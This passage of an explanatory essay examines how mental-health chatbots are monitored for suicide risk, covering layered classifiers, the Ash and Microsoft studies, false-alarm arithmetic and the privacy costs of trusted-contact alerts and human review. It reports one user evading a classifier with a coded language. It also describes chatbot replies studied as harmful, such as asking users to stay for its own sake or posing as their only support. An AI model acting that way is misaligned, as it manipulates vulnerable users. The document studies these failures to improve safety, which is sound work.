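GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly on the original and reworded tests by reading the whole transcript. This supports having a language model read the conversation instead of reducing it to a few numbers, at least over eight turns. Reading 400 turns would cost far more, and classifiers often miss unsafe passages in long text.

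*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tests a tracker on more relevant material: 662 multi-turn conversations, 286 of them about self-harm. The classifier first flagged a risk an average of 1.90 turns away from where human annotators did, with a median difference of zero. When the annotators disagreed with each other, they differed by an average of 1.97 turns. Adding the safety layer also moved the chatbot's replies closer to what clinicians preferred, on a scale that penalises both too little and too much escalation. However, three-quarters of the conversations were unsafe, a far higher share than in general chatbot use, so the test doesn't show how many alarms would be false in normal use.

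### A separate classifier in a real app

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. All the users had agreed to share their data for research, so they may differ from other users.

Ash's conversational model is trained to recognise risk and recommend crisis services. Separately, a fast classifier looks for possible signs of suicide or self-harm in the user's messages, and a slower language model checks the messages it flags. If the second model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. This extra monitoring helps if the user changes the subject straight after a disclosure, but it would end more than 200 turns before Dana's message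 about the cat.

A judge model checked each conversation four times for cases the classifier had missed. Psychologists reviewed the conversations that only the judge model had flagged and confirmed that 80 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of these. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

These results are good evidence for using two layers. In one conversation, a user set up a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger. Later messages in the code did not trigger the classifier, but the conversational model decoded them and gave crisis resources. The model had the user's explanation of the code in its context, so the conversation history improved protection in this case.

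Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is three failures among the 800 conversations the judge model flagged. The 800 conversations include 264 in which psychologists found no risk. The failure rate was 3.75% among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. The classifier had flagged the other 456, so it caught at most 85% of the real cases, assuming all 456 were real.

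Clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had labelled them. They found genuine risk in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. That is encouraging, but six cases are so few that the true failure rate could still be almost 40%. The study also pools conversations of all lengths, starting from three messages, so it cannot show whether protection weakened in the longest ones.

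### Tracking the chatbot's replies

A tracker can also watch the chatbot instead of the user. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, describe a system for detecting eight kinds of reply that might contribute to psychological harm over time. All the researchers work at Microsoft. In four of the eight, the chatbot claims consciousness, emotions, a body or human experiences. In the others, it:

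- asks the user to stay for its own sake
- presents itself as a replacement for other people
- promises unconditional agreement
- encourages the user to violate someone's privacy

A classifier that needs little compute first picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks them. On human-labelled replies, 86% of the system's detections were correct on average, and it found 76% of the real examples. One person did all the labelling, and some behaviours were rare, so the figures for individual behaviours are less certain.

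The team then ran the system on 705 conversations from DelusionEval, the collection from people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots. It flagged 14.9% of replies, compared with 1.5% in a broad sample of ordinary chats. After one of these behaviours appeared, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely to appear in the next reply as in an average one, and asking the user to stay was the most persistent.

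This clustering makes it useful to count detections across a conversation, but it does not prove that each bad reply causes the next. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 4% of all replies, but only in a quarter of conversations, where it occurs at random in 16% of replies. The behaviour would be four times as likely as average after each occurrence, even though no conversation got worse as it went on. To detect erosion, a developer would need to check whether the rate rises within individual conversations.

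A tracker can estimate how much danger Dana is in from her messages, and if it tracks the chatbot's replies as well, it can detect when the chatbot starts presenting itself as her only support. The eight behaviours would need additions for suicide, since none of them covers giving dangerous instructions or ceasing to recommend outside help. Akpinar and colleagues also stress that detecting one of these behaviours is not evidence that the user has been harmed.

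### Why most alarms can be false

Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and imagine a detector that catches 90% of these people and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. For every million users in a week:

| | People | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| No such signs | 998,500 | 9,985 |
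| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

The detector misses 150 people at risk, and 1,350 of its 11,335 alarms, or about 12%, are correct. OpenAI compares the problem of false alarms to testing for rare diseases, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Catching more of the people at risk would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector found 99% of them, that share would be only 13%. At the original detection rate, clearing 99.9% of other users instead of 99% would raise it to 57%. A second check can have a similar effect. If it kept 90% of the correct alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 71% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but the system would now miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk. This calculation assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes, though a second language model might well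 misread the same dark joke.

The random sample of 600 Ash conversations provides a real example. The judge model correctly cleared 99.2% of the conversations without risk, but only six of its 11 alarms were correct. Its alarms were more reliable than those in the ChatGPT example mainly because 1% of the conversations involved risk, compared with 0.15% in that example.

False alarms also build up over time. If each user who is not at risk had an independent 1% chance of triggering one each week, about 41% would trigger at least one in a year. In practice, some people, such as a crime novelist or a nurse who often asks about overdoses, would probably trigger them repeatedly. Fewer people would then trigger a false alarm, but some would trigger one almost every week.

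### What an alarm should trigger

Whether 12% accuracy is good enough depends on how the system responds to an alarm. It may be acceptable if the alarm only makes the next few replies more careful, because a mistake then usually leads to an unnecessary question or a slightly guarded answer. OpenAI uses its safety context this way, to calm the conversation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. Mishra and colleagues propose responding to misuse in steps, from asking about the user's intent to ending the conversation, but ending it is unsuitable for someone who may be suicidal.

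Even careful replies raise a privacy objection, because the software has to keep and use sensitive information that the person may not want stored. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that turning off memory or personalisation does not stop ChatGPT from using earlier context for safety. OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* says this also applies to temporary chats, which create no memories while they remain temporary. Someone who picks a temporary chat to discuss something painful may reasonably expect a clean start, and may say less if they learn that ChatGPT can still draw on earlier conversations.

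The argument for having no opt-out is that a person at the greatest risk might use it. However, OpenAI lets users review, correct and delete ordinary memories but describes no equivalent for safety summaries. Letting people correct factual errors would be a reasonable compromise, especially given the factuality score. Someone planning suicide could use this to remove a true warning, so OpenAI might need to check corrections before accepting them.

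Contacting another person calls for much stronger evidence. ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature, introduced in May 2026 and described in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, lets an adult name one person for OpenAI to alert. The contact must accept an invitation within a week. If the automated system later detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then read the conversation, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, without quotations or a transcript.

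The feature addresses several privacy objections because users opt in beforehand, know whom OpenAI will alert and can remove the contact at any time. But an alert still reveals something very private, and it may be wrong. NDTV warns that some users may feel alerts intrude on what had been a safe place to talk. This could matter most to people who turned to a chatbot because they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, the most common reason in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. They may decline to name a contact, or stop confiding in ChatGPT once they have one.

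The feature also helps only people who set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that setting it up may be difficult for someone already in crisis. OpenAI could invite people to choose a contact when they open an account.

Human review reduces the number of false alerts, but it requires strangers to read intimate conversations. In the ChatGPT example, 88% of the people whose conversations went to reviewers would have shown no explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each review took five minutes, the company would need about 24 full-time reviewers for every million users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that reviewers of flagged accounts work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. They may look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns in a user's behaviour over time, which better informs their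 judgement but is more intrusive. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing detectors on synthetic or research data so that companies need not routinely read live conversations. This would help a company measure a detector's accuracy, but it could not establish whether a particular person is currently in danger.

Reviewers can prevent harm only if they can take some useful action. The Raine family's lawyers allege that nobody acted on Adam's flagged messages. One possible action is calling the police, which OpenAI was not doing for self-harm cases in August 2025. But a police visit can be frightening, and the fear of one may stop people from disclosing suicidal thoughts.

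OpenAI accepts more intrusion for teenagers. Its *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says that it will try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who has suicidal thoughts, and may turn to the authorities if it cannot reach them. To identify teenagers, the company is building a system that estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, and it may ask for identification in some places. OpenAI acknowledges that this compromises adults' privacy but considers it worthwhile. For a teenager, the larger danger may be that the distress comes from home, in which case calling the parents could make things worse.
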